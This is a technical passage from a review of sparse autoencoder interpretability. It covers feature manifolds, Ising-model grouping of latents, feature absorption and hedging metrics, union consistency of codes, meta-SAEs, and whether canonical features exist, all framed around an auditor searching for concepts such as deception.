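An auditor usually doesn't know in advance which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues find groups from the pattern of which latents fire, ignoring their strengths. They set $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

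The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other when all the others are held fixed, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent given the others.

The temperature example shows why holding the other latents fixed matters. Suppose 1% of tokens concern temperature, with values spread evenly over the range. The cold and hot latents each fire on 0.5% of tokens and never together, so their ordinary correlation is only −0.005. But when the mild latent fires, exactly one of the other two nearly always fires too, so their correlation on those tokens is close to −1. The Ising model gives the cold and hot latents a strongly negative coupling with each other and gives each a positive coupling with the mild latent.

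Positive couplings throughout a small group suggest capture, since the latents fire together. Negative couplings throughout a large group suggest shattering, and a large group with both signs suggests dilution. Because the sign varies between these cases, Bhalla and colleagues cluster latents by the absolute size of their couplings, then check that the codes in each cluster vary along only a few dimensions. In a BatchTopK dictionary for Llama, this recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also recovered a group they hadn't looked for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

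They compared five measures of similarity between latents, using the top three latents for each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the chance that one latent fires given that another does) separated the three concepts most clearly. The correlation of activation strengths failed. Decoder cosine similarity also failed, because latents that share a manifold needn't point in similar directions. For example, if the cold and hot latents alone captured the temperature range, they would fire together at almost every temperature, but their directions would be perpendicular.

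The test used only nine latents, chosen with the help of labels, and Engels and colleagues did find their circles by cosine similarity, which can work when a dictionary has many latents close together along a curve. It may therefore be worth running both methods.

### Problems with reading latents one at a time

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain many of the disappointing results with SAEs. Different runs may learn different latents because many tilings fit a curve equally well. Automatic labels may be poor because each latent covers only a fragment of the concept. Steering with one latent may fail because it pushes the activation off the manifold. In the temperature example, adding the hot latent at full strength to the activation for a text about 0 °C gives $(1,1)$, which has the direction for 20 °C but is 1.41 times the normal length.

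Bhalla and colleagues have the best evidence for their explanation of why dictionaries differ between runs. Individual latents matched poorly across their dictionaries, but the dictionaries' codes aligned strongly on inputs from any one manifold. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that many unstable latents respond to word fragments or punctuation, so manifolds probably don't account for all of the instability. The explanation of failed steering is more speculative, because Bhalla and colleagues steered between averages of raw activations and didn't compare steering single latents with steering groups.

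They also warn that grouping latents afterwards is unreliable, "a workaround, not a solution". Many latents respond to more than one concept, which blurs the pattern of co-activation, and diluted manifolds don't produce clean clusters. An incomplete group can also give a wrong reading that looks normal. Suppose recipes have their own hot latent, which the auditor's group lacks. In a recipe at 30 °C, only the mild latent in the group fires, with a strength of 0.54, and the weighted average is 20 °C. The total strength has halved, so an auditor should track it along with the average. However, a weaker mention of temperature could cause the same drop.

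### Context as movement along a manifold

If context moved a concept smoothly through a subspace, for example as a text became more formal, an auditor could treat context as another continuous variable and group the latents in the same way. How well this comparison holds depends partly on whether the points between known values represent anything in the model.

The evidence on weekdays conflicts. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted a curve through the average activations for the seven days at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along the curve shifted the model's answer smoothly from one day to the next, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't adjacent. The same contrast appeared for months, letters and ages.

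In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the steering at layer 2 of the same model, which leaves many more layers to process the result. The output then changed in steps, staying nearly constant around each day and shifting quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" moves the representation towards Sunday, suggesting that the circle might also represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but the largest was 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation along the circle, up to halfway to the next day, changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

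The layer-28 result may mostly reflect the final conversion into words, so the evidence favours seven separate states. If so, a dictionary with one latent per day would describe the model correctly, even though it would look like shattering. Temperature and colour may differ because their values are continuous.

To test the effect of context directly, Gupta and colleagues also took nearly 50,000 web excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday, and replaced the day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven representations together, rescaled them somewhat, and barely rotated them. In the plane of the ring, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius. Subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days reduced the scatter to 0.23.

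The shared shift is large enough to matter because neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter were Gaussian and equal in all directions, about a third of the activations would lie closer to another day's average before the correction, and under 1% would after it. A latent that relied on the plane alone would often fire for the wrong day, but an SAE can use thousands of other dimensions and should usually separate the days much better.

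A shared shift fits the assumption in Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, that

$$x = \phi(z) + \eta(\xi),$$

where $z$ is the concept's value and $\xi$ is everything else in the input. Modell uses labelled examples to recover the curve $\phi$ without a dictionary. The method searches for functions of the value that a linear probe can predict from the activations, then finds the direction that goes with each. For the release years of songs, films and books, it recovered a curve in Llama 2 7B that could steer the model's answers. If context rotated the concept, $\phi$ would depend on $\xi$, and one fit across all contexts would blur several curves together. Fitting each context separately would reveal this.

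Factuality doesn't follow the weekday pattern. The margin that Lampinen and colleagues measured reversed, and a shift shared by both answers to a question couldn't have caused that. Short excerpts that end in a weekday also change the context much less than a role-play does.

The comparison with a manifold fits even less well when there are no intermediate contexts. The mild latent links the cold and hot latents because it fires with each of them, but no latent similarly links deception in prose to deception in chat. The two deception latents exclude each other, but the prose latent also excludes a chat latent for the weather, so a negative coupling doesn't show that two latents share a concept. If the dictionary has a latent that marks chat transcripts, the Ising model may explain the exclusion through that latent and leave no coupling between the two deception latents.

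An auditor can use labelled examples to test whether a dictionary represents a concept with the same latents in different contexts. The auditor writes a version of the same passage for each value of the concept, then subtracts the average across versions from both the activations and the latents' contributions, which leaves the part that depends on the value. The auditor then selects a group of latents in one context and calculates its restricted R² in another. If the score drops but a group newly selected in the second context does well, the dictionary uses different latents for the concept in the two contexts. If no group of reasonable size does well, the dictionary has either diluted the concept in the second context or failed to represent it.

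## Testing whether a specific latent has absorbed a general one

In feature absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. This can happen even if the general concept keeps the same direction in every context. In one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, for example, a latent fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short".

### Why the general latent goes silent

Absorption usually requires one concept to imply another. For example, the word "short" begins with S, as do many other words, so "begins with S" is the parent and "short" is the child. Suppose the model represents the parent along a unit vector $p$ and the child along a perpendicular unit vector $c$, both with strength 1. The activation is then $p + c$ for "short" and $p$ for a generic S word.

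A dictionary with one latent along $p$ and another along $c$ needs both to reconstruct $p + c$, so the code sums to 2. If the child latent points along $(p + c)/\sqrt2$ instead, it reconstructs the same activation by itself, with a strength of 1.414. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower L1 penalty and uses one active latent instead of two. The merged latent can take the place of the one along $c$ because the child never occurs without the parent, so the dictionary doesn't need to be larger.

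For absorption to work, the parent latent must not activate on "short". Its encoder direction can be $p - c$, which gives 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$. Its decoder direction is still $p$, so an auditor who checked only the decoder would find nothing wrong.

Chanin and colleagues proved that the loss falls steadily on the way to this arrangement. Let the parent's encoder read along $p - \delta c$ and let the child's decoder direction be $c + \delta p$, scaled to length one, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction stays exact throughout, while the code for "short" sums to

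$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 to 1.414. (Their own version leaves the direction unscaled, so the sum falls from 2 to 1.) A strong child makes absorption more attractive. If the child is five times as strong as the parent, merging saves 90% of what the parent latent would have added to the code, compared with 59% when they are equally strong.

In toy experiments with four features, SAEs recovered every feature when all four were independent and showed absorption when one feature (the child) implied another (the parent). The absorption was often partial. When the parent's strength varied slightly, the parent latent still fired weakly on typical inputs with the child, at 0.22 instead of 1. When the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. A BatchTopK SAE also absorbed the parent, because leaving the parent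 latent off lets another latent fire within the limit on active latents.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that feature hierarchies create partial minima, where training can settle on a pattern of absorption. For example, one latent might respond only to border collies and another to all other breeds of dog.

However, training doesn't always find a solution just because it has a lower loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic activations with 256 features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some or all of the features were in parent-child pairs. No SAE recovered the whole dictionary, and none merged two features under a strict definition. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with codes 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. The setting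 was crowded, with up to eight features present on average in only 64 dimensions, and a linear encoder may not be able to read features reliably there. The result is still a good reason to measure absorption in each dictionary rather than infer it from the theory.

### The missing word

The dictionary that misses "short" comes from Gemma Scope and has about 16,000 latents at layer 3, with an average of 59 active per token. Its latent 6510 classifies words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

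Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues found that ablating it reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than ablating any other latent did. When they removed the S component from latent 1085's direction and repeated the ablation, it no longer had a significant effect, so the model was using that component rather than other information about the word. An auditor who saw a label like "the word short" would have no reason to look for S information in this latent.

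### The absorption rate

To find such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues introduced the absorption rate in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Train a logistic regression for each letter on the raw activations. This is the reference probe. Hold out 20% of the words for the remaining steps.
2. Find the letter's main latents by k-sparse probing with the 0.03 threshold, so that ordinary splits don't count as absorption.
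3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200, use a random sample of 200.
4. For each of these words, estimate how much ablating each latent changes
$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \ne y} g[l],$$
where $g[l]$ is the model's score for letter $l$ as the next token and $y$ is the correct letter.
5. Count the word as absorbed if the latent whose ablation lowers $m$ the most has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and lowers $m$ by at least 1.0 more than the runner-up does.

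The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they report that any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 works about as well. The "short" case passes easily because latent 1085 has an ablation effect above 6 and every other latent has one well below 0.5.

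They applied the test to Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at layers 0 to 17. The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, varied a lot between letters, and had no obvious pattern across layers. Absorption also appeared in L1 and TopK dictionaries for smaller models. Choosing a different L0 didn't solve the problem. In the sparsest dictionaries, letter latents had high precision and low recall, while the reverse was true in the densest.

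The rate probably understates absorption, because it ignores cases where the main latents fire weakly or where several latents absorb the feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating latents on the original word has little effect.

A low absorption rate doesn't mean that a latent is reliable. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50 whose main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of the words starting with a given letter, although no other latent had absorbed the rest. Those dictionaries had no latent for the letter. An auditor should therefore report recall alongside the absorption rate.

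### What later metrics changed

SAEBench, a collection of tests for comparing dictionaries, includes a revised absorption score. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, replaced the ablation with a projection onto the probe's direction $p$, which works at every layer. With $z_i$ as the strength of latent $i$ and $d_i$ as its decoder direction, they calculate

$$\text{score} = \frac{A}{A+M}, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p .$$

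The score is zero if the main latents account for the activation's whole projection onto $p$. Otherwise, it is the absorbing latents' share of what the dictionary contributes along $p$. The score is 1 when the main latents do not fire, as on "short". In the toy example where the parent latent fired at 0.22, the score would be about 0.78, while the 2024 rate would not count the case. SAEBench averages the score over all the words the probe gets right and publishes one minus the result, so a higher published number means less absorption.

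The default settings count any latent outside the main group with a positive projection as absorbing, however small that projection is, so chance overlaps can add up. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Suppose a main latent with a cosine of 0.6 fires alongside 58 unrelated latents of equal strength. About half of those have a positive projection, and together they contribute roughly 0.48, so the score can reach about 0.45 without any absorption. Real latents are neither random nor equally strong, so the actual bias could be much smaller. An auditor can allow for this bias by comparing the score with its value in a context where the main latents have high recall.

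Dalili and Mahdavi also report a stricter count. It includes a case only if the main latents are inactive and a single other latent, with a cosine of at least 0.025, supplies at least 40% of the projection. They applied it to families of concepts as well as to first letters.

### Narrow dictionaries and the wrong L0

Wider dictionaries absorb more, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that narrow ones have a different problem, which they call hedging. When a dictionary has no latent for a feature, reconstruction error pushes some of that feature into the latents for correlated features.

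In Chanin and colleagues' simplest case, the SAE has only one latent, the parent feature occurs on 25% of inputs, and the child feature occurs on a fifth of those. A latent that points along the parent alone leaves an average squared error of 0.05. In an SAE without offsets, the best single direction adds 0.24 of the child for each unit of the parent, which lowers the error to 0.038. The SAE they trained learned almost the same mixture, with about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other.

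Hedging affects the encoder and decoder alike, while absorption makes them differ. To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer but persisted at 65,536, so an auditor can't avoid both problems by choosing the right width.

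A wrong L0 also makes latents mix features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic activations from 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average, and trained a dictionary with an L0 of only 5. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary limited to the same L0, so training favors the wrong dictionary. They proved that below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum. Too low an L0 affected every latent, but many stayed correct when it was too high. Raising the L0 later in training didn't fully repair the damage.

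The true L0 of a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by finding the L0 at which the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions is lowest, because this similarity rises when latents mix the same features. The method worked on synthetic data, and in Gemma 2 2B its estimate matched the L0 with the best sparse-probing results. They therefore think most commonly used dictionaries are too sparse. An L0 that suits short passages could also be too low late in a long text, though their experiments didn't vary text length.

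### A different meaning of absorption

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, predict when a dictionary should represent a family of concepts by its parent instead of its children. In their model, each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the parent's direction, $r_i$ is specific to the child, and all of these are perpendicular unit vectors. Each active latent costs $\lambda$. If $k$ children are present at once, the two options cost

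$$\text{one latent per child: } \lambda k, \qquad \text{parent latent only: } \lambda + \alpha^2 k .$$

The parent latent needs only one active latent but loses what distinguishes the children. It is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 with two children present and 0.33 with four.

Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that the parent latent replaces the children, which is close to the reverse of the original meaning. In their other option, which they call child coding, each child latent contains the parent's direction and no parent latent fires. This is what happens on "short". A word has only one identity at a time, so $k = 1$, and with a single child, using a parent latent never lowers the loss. Their theory therefore agrees with the original account of "short", but under a different name. Zhang and colleagues warn against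 comparing claims that use "absorption" in different senses.

The evidence for Zhang and colleagues' threshold is mixed. It matched all 30 synthetic settings to within 15%, but they checked this by comparing the losses directly, without training an SAE. Trained TopK dictionaries matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. The first test on a real model, Pythia 160M, failed: they had committed in advance to a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41, apparently because their measure depended on family size. They then developed another measure, which compares the parent's and the children's similarity to decoder directions. On held-out word families, its correlations with the predicted threshold were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. This is reasonable evidence about how a dictionary's directions are arranged in one small model, but an auditor can't use it to find which occurrences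 of a concept a latent misses.

### When context is the more specific concept

Deception in a role-play is still deception, so "deceiving someone while playing a role" could be a child of "deceiving someone". If the dictionary has a latent for the child, the general deception latent may not activate when the deception happens in a role-play. This is inferred from how absorption works. The experiments on absorption tested letters and families of words, and didn't vary the role, language or format of a conversation.

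The inference is strongest if the model has a feature that occurs only when the general concept does, such as a feature for a deceitful character when the general concept is deception. A feature for role-play in general doesn't meet this condition, because most role-play is honest. A dictionary could still combine role-play and deception in a third latent, as with red triangles, so that one latent is active instead of two, but the third latent would take up another place in the dictionary. Training would be more likely to produce such a latent for a common combination than for a rare one.

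Absorption by context leaves a different trace from a rotation of the concept's direction. A probe from ordinary prose loses recall in role-play after a rotation, but after absorption it still works and only the general latent fails. The auditor can test for this by adapting the absorption metrics:

1. Choose the main latents on ordinary prose, then collect the role-play examples that the prose probe detects but these latents miss.
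2. Project the contribution of every other active latent onto the probe's direction, and look for one or a few that supply most of what is missing.
3. Calculate the absorption score, like recall, for each context separately.
4. Remove the probe's direction from the suspected latents, as in the "short" experiment, and check whether this eliminates their effect on the output.

The last step is harder for deception than for spelling, because often no single next token shows whether the model is using the concept. Without that step, the projection shows only that the latent contains the direction, not that the model uses it. If the second step finds no such latent, the concept is probably in the reconstruction error, and adding latents to the group won't help.

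### How reliable the scores are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the SAEBench metrics by rerunning them with new random seeds, tracking them through training, and comparing them with ground truth on synthetic data where possible. Two of them failed at their standard settings. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures whether ablating a few latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether ablating the latents for one class leaves the other classes intact. With 500 latents ablated, both scores got worse as the dictionaries trained.

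The audit left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one fault rather than measuring overall quality, so the score's noise and accuracy are still open questions. Karvonen and colleagues had pointed to SCR and absorption as the metrics that separated dictionary designs most clearly. SCR later failed, so clear separation is not good evidence that a metric measures what it should.

The absorption test is also likely to be noisy because it starts with sparse probing. On SAEBench's standard probing datasets, two single-latent accuracies have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, while adding a main latent in the absorption test requires an F1 gain of only 0.03. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the metrics and tasks differ, but a latent near the threshold could easily be in the main group on one run and not on the next. When it is left out, the cases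 it covers may count as absorbed.

Small differences between dictionaries are unreliable. When Chanin compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three seeds, the differences between variants exceeded noise on only 7 of 34 measurements, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable concept test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. An absorption test for an audit would probably also be more reliable with many concepts and contexts, and with repeated runs on new splits of the data. An auditor could also run the test on synthetic activations with a known hierarchy, where the correct absorption rate can be calculated.

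## Testing whether latents combine as separate concepts

If latents stand for separate concepts, the code for "yellow shovel" should contain every latent that fires on "shovel", plus some for "yellow". Auditors depend on this because a deception latent chosen on short, plain examples is useful only if it keeps firing when the text also contains role-play or a second language.

Bolik and colleagues tested this for whole codes instead of single latents. They call the set of latents active on an input its signature. A dictionary has union consistency if the signature of a combined input is the union of the signatures of its parts:

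$$S_{ij} = S_i \cup S_j .$$

They first checked that an SAE can behave this way. They built 50-dimensional activations from 10, 50 or 100 known, nearly perpendicular directions, each present a fifth of the time, and trained L1 dictionaries of various widths. They then compared the signature of each pair of features with the union of the two features' separate signatures. The overlap (shared latents divided by all latents in either set) was mostly between 0.8 and 1. When narrow dictionaries had lower overlap, they were mainly missing expected latents and seldom added unexpected ones, perhaps because of hedging.

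Wide dictionaries also did well with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of 5,000 features is present a fifth of the time, a typical training activation contains 1,000 of them, far too many for an SAE's encoder to separate in 1,000 dimensions. A latent that responds to a broad mixture of features and fires on nearly everything would pass the test trivially.

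### Adding adjectives to a noun

For real models, Bolik and colleagues built 200 chains of phrases, each starting with a noun and adding up to five compatible adjectives for things like colour, size and condition. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a ..." and compared signatures only on the noun's tokens. If $t_0$ is the bare noun and $t_k$ the phrase with $k$ adjectives, the lost-latent rate is

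$$R^{(k)} = \frac{|S(t_0) \setminus S(t_k)|}{|S(t_0)|},$$

the share of the noun's original latents that no longer fire.

Suppose five latents fire on "shovel": tool (strength 6), digging (4), noun after "a" (2), metal (1) and household object (1). On "yellow shovel", the tool, digging and household object latents still fire, and latents for yellow and toys also fire. Two of the original five have stopped firing, so the rate of loss is 40%. But both were weak, accounting for only 5 of the 58 units of squared strength, or 9%. One of them should also have stopped firing, because the noun no longer comes straight after "a".

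The researchers measured the rate in five sizes of Gemma 3, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. With one adjective, the rate was lowest in the early layers and levelled off at around 50% in the deeper ones. With five adjectives, it was roughly 20 percentage points higher. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and the rate rose more slowly after the second.

Bolik and colleagues point out that a TopK dictionary can't pass this test, because each new latent displaces an old one. If 64 latents are active on every token and "yellow" brings in 10 new ones, 10 others must drop out, so the rate is at least 10/64, or about 16%. Only the GPT-2 dictionaries have this limit, but the rates for the others were about as high.

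These numbers are large enough to rule out reading a code as a simple list of concepts. They don't show how much information about the noun is lost, because a barely active latent counts as much toward the rate as a strongly active one. An auditor who repeats the test should also report the share of squared activation strength that is lost, and measure the rate for a harmless edit, such as changing "This is a shovel" to "That is a shovel".

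### Where the lost latents go

Bolik and colleagues looked for the lost latents in earlier layers by applying the same dictionary there. They also examined each latent's pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before the activation function either passes it on or sets it to zero. They counted a pre-activation as near zero if its size was below the latent's learned threshold, or below 0.1 for designs without one. The results for one adjective were:

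| Model | SAE type | Lost latents that fired in an earlier layer | Pre-activations of those latents on the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | Typically 50–80% at the middle-layer peak | Mostly near zero |
| GPT-2 Small | TopK | Typically 50–80% at the middle-layer peak | Few near zero or negative |
| Llama 3.1 8B | JumpReLU | About 40% throughout | Near zero more often than negative |
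| Mistral 7B | ReLU | About 80%, in the few layers with an SAE | Almost all negative |

So the model often did represent what a lost latent stands for, but at an earlier layer than the one the auditor was reading.

The last column may reflect the activation functions more than the models. A ReLU latent is off only when its pre-activation is zero or negative. A JumpReLU latent is also off when its pre-activation is positive but below the threshold, and a TopK latent can be off with a high pre-activation if enough others are higher. In JumpReLU dictionaries, many lost latents are close to firing, so an auditor who reads the pre-activations directly might recover some of them, though with more false alarms.

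The cause of the losses is still unclear. It may be interference, where the added concept's direction overlaps with the encoder directions of other latents and pushes them below their thresholds. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of decoder directions to the activations for bare nouns. In some Gemma layers, mixtures with only positive coefficients removed about as many latents as real adjectives did. But these were mainly early and middle layers, whereas the losses from real adjectives grew with depth. The mixtures also had the same norm as the activation, which is a severe disturbance.

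They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because Matryoshka dictionaries, which are meant to reduce it, showed similar trends. That comparison is weak because only the Gemma dictionaries were Matryoshka, so the model differed as well as the dictionary design. A better reason for doubt is that few dictionaries would have a latent specifically for yellow shovels. The model itself may also represent an object differently when it is described. A probe for "shovel" trained on nouns alone could test this, because it would still work on the longer phrases if only the dictionary's latents responded differently.

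### Similar codes and human categories

Bolik and colleagues also compared signatures with human judgements of typicality, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. They ranked each category's members by how much their signatures overlapped with the signature of the category's name. The correlation with human rankings was around zero for most categories.

Dictionaries did somewhat better at sorting words into categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with human categories, clustering by signature scored 0.30 at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.43 for the cosine similarity of raw activations. In Gemma 3 27B, signatures scored between 0.27 and 0.44 depending on the dictionary, compared with 0.40 for raw activations.

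The raw activations also match human typicality rankings poorly, so the poor match is only weak evidence against the dictionaries. Similarity between signatures followed similarity between activations at the same layer fairly well. If two inputs have similar codes, an auditor can therefore take that as some evidence that the model represents the inputs similarly, but not that a person would consider them similar.

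### Taking decoder directions apart

A latent may also combine several concepts from the start. Leask and colleagues call units canonical if they form a unique and complete list of parts that can't be broken down further. They tested completeness with SAE stitching. To test whether latents break down further, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's decoder directions.

The first dictionary had 49,152 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, so the meta-SAE had 49,152 vectors to learn from. It described each decoder direction $d_i$ as

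$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j m_{ij}\, e_j, \qquad m_{ij} \ge 0,$$

using 2,304 meta-latents with directions $e_j$, of which about four were active per latent. It explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions.

The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. An earlier post by three of the researchers (Bart, Michael and Patrick) lists six parts with their strengths: science (0.31), prominent figures (0.30), astronomy (0.25), German names and words (0.21), electricity and energy (0.20), and words starting with a capital E (0.19). If these directions were perpendicular, they would account for only about 37% of the latent's squared length. The rest probably contains much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

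To check the labels, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so identifying the general topic would often have been enough.

The 55% figure is far higher than chance would give, so the decoder directions do share structure. Any set of vectors can be decomposed to some extent, but the best four of 2,304 random directions would typically capture only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and training the directions wouldn't close most of that gap.

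That structure needn't consist of parts that the model uses. A meta-SAE might describe the two directions in the earlier two-context example as a shared part plus or minus a correction, even if the model didn't use the shared part. Any two directions that aren't exactly opposite have such a shared part.

Absorption gives a more specific explanation for the Einstein latent. Einstein was always a physicist, German-born and famous, so one latent that contains all these directions avoids the need for several separate ones, just as the latent for "short" contains the S direction. Bart and colleagues make this argument themselves, and they don't claim that meta-latents are the true units. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) turns the method into a training penalty against latents that decompose easily, but grants that Einstein may still be a good use of a dictionary entry.

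An intervention would be better evidence that the parts affect the model's output. Bart and colleagues replaced GPT-2's Tokyo latent with its Paris latent, which changed Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency together. Swapping only some of the meta-latents changed the language to French and the currency to the euro but left the city in Japan. But they found the successful swaps by trying every combination, and one that moved Tokyo to France used a meta-latent labelled as words ending in "-us". This makes it doubtful that the labels describe what the meta-latents do.

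A meta-SAE may be most useful to an auditor for finding latents that belong together. In one experiment, a latent for the word "talk" split into seven in a larger dictionary, including separate ones for "talk" as a noun and at the start of a sentence. The listed latents all shared a meta-latent for speaking. Two deception latents that never fire together could also share a meta-latent, and an auditor who had found one could then use it to find the other. But Bart and colleagues trained this meta-SAE on eight dictionaries at once, and they suspect that the shared meta-latent arose partly because broad latents were repeated across those dictionaries.

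### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that canonical units do exist and that dictionaries miss them mostly when they are too small or too sparse. Their uniqueness theorem has three conditions:

1. Every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from one fixed list of $M$ directions, with nonnegative strengths.
2. Combinations of these directions never nearly cancel. If $A$ is the matrix of directions, $\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Two different codes with $K$ features each therefore can't give the same activation.
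3. Every set of $K$ features occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary too freely to fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces.

Under these conditions, no other dictionary that meets the second condition can fit the activations exactly with the same $M$ and $K$. No dictionary of any size can fit them exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents, and a smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ on some inputs.

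The proof uses intersections. Each set of $K$ features spans a flat $K$-dimensional region, and some group of latents has to span the same region. If two sets of features have only "red" in common, their regions meet in a single line, the direction for red. The matching groups of latents span the same two regions, so one of the latents has to point along that line.

The third condition excludes composite latents. A single latent for red triangles reproduces only one ratio of "red" to "triangle", so it fails when the two strengths vary separately. If the German part of Einstein always had the same strength relative to the rest, we couldn't tell from the activations whether there was one feature or several.

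Real text doesn't satisfy the third condition, since no word starts with both S and T. A second theorem needs less. It requires each feature to be absent reasonably often when any other is present, and strengths to cover their whole range in any combination that does occur. It also allows the dictionary to be too small and to fit only approximately, provided it uses the right $K$. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs with the $i$-th most common feature, a dictionary of $m$ latents that comes close enough to the lowest possible error recovers that feature whenever

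$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j ,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls as $i^{-1.5}$, it covers on the order of $m^{1/3}$ features, or about 50 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, up to a constant. Peng and colleagues' simulated dictionaries recovered far more. In a different synthetic test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The recovered features were the most common ones, as the theorem predicts, but there were few of them.

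A third theorem covers features that imply one another. Peng and colleagues derive from it that a general latent lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. They tested this on Gemini text embeddings by finding the best latent for words starting with "a" and measuring its recall on different groups of those words:

| Latents in the dictionary | Active per text | Words with "ab" | Words with "ap" | Words with "as" |
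|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent did return, but the largest dictionary also had four times as many active latents. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had as many, so the sparsity budget seems to matter more than the width. Chanin and colleagues may have found the opposite trend, with more absorption in wider dictionaries, because their sparsity budget didn't grow with width.

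### Whether canonical units exist

Peng and colleagues would describe the Einstein latent as a "molecule", a mixture of true features that a dictionary learns when too few latents can be active at once. The GPT-2 dictionary with the Einstein latent averaged 42 active latents per token. If Peng and colleagues are right, a meta-SAE should explain much less of a dictionary that has enough latents and lets more of them be active per token. Their own decompositions into molecules can't settle this, because they use the latents of their largest dictionary in place of the true features.

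The evidence on uniqueness is also mixed. When Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, fewer than half of the latents matched. But when Leask and colleagues compared L1 dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents had a close match in the other dictionary. Their matching rule was looser because it allowed several latents to match the same one.

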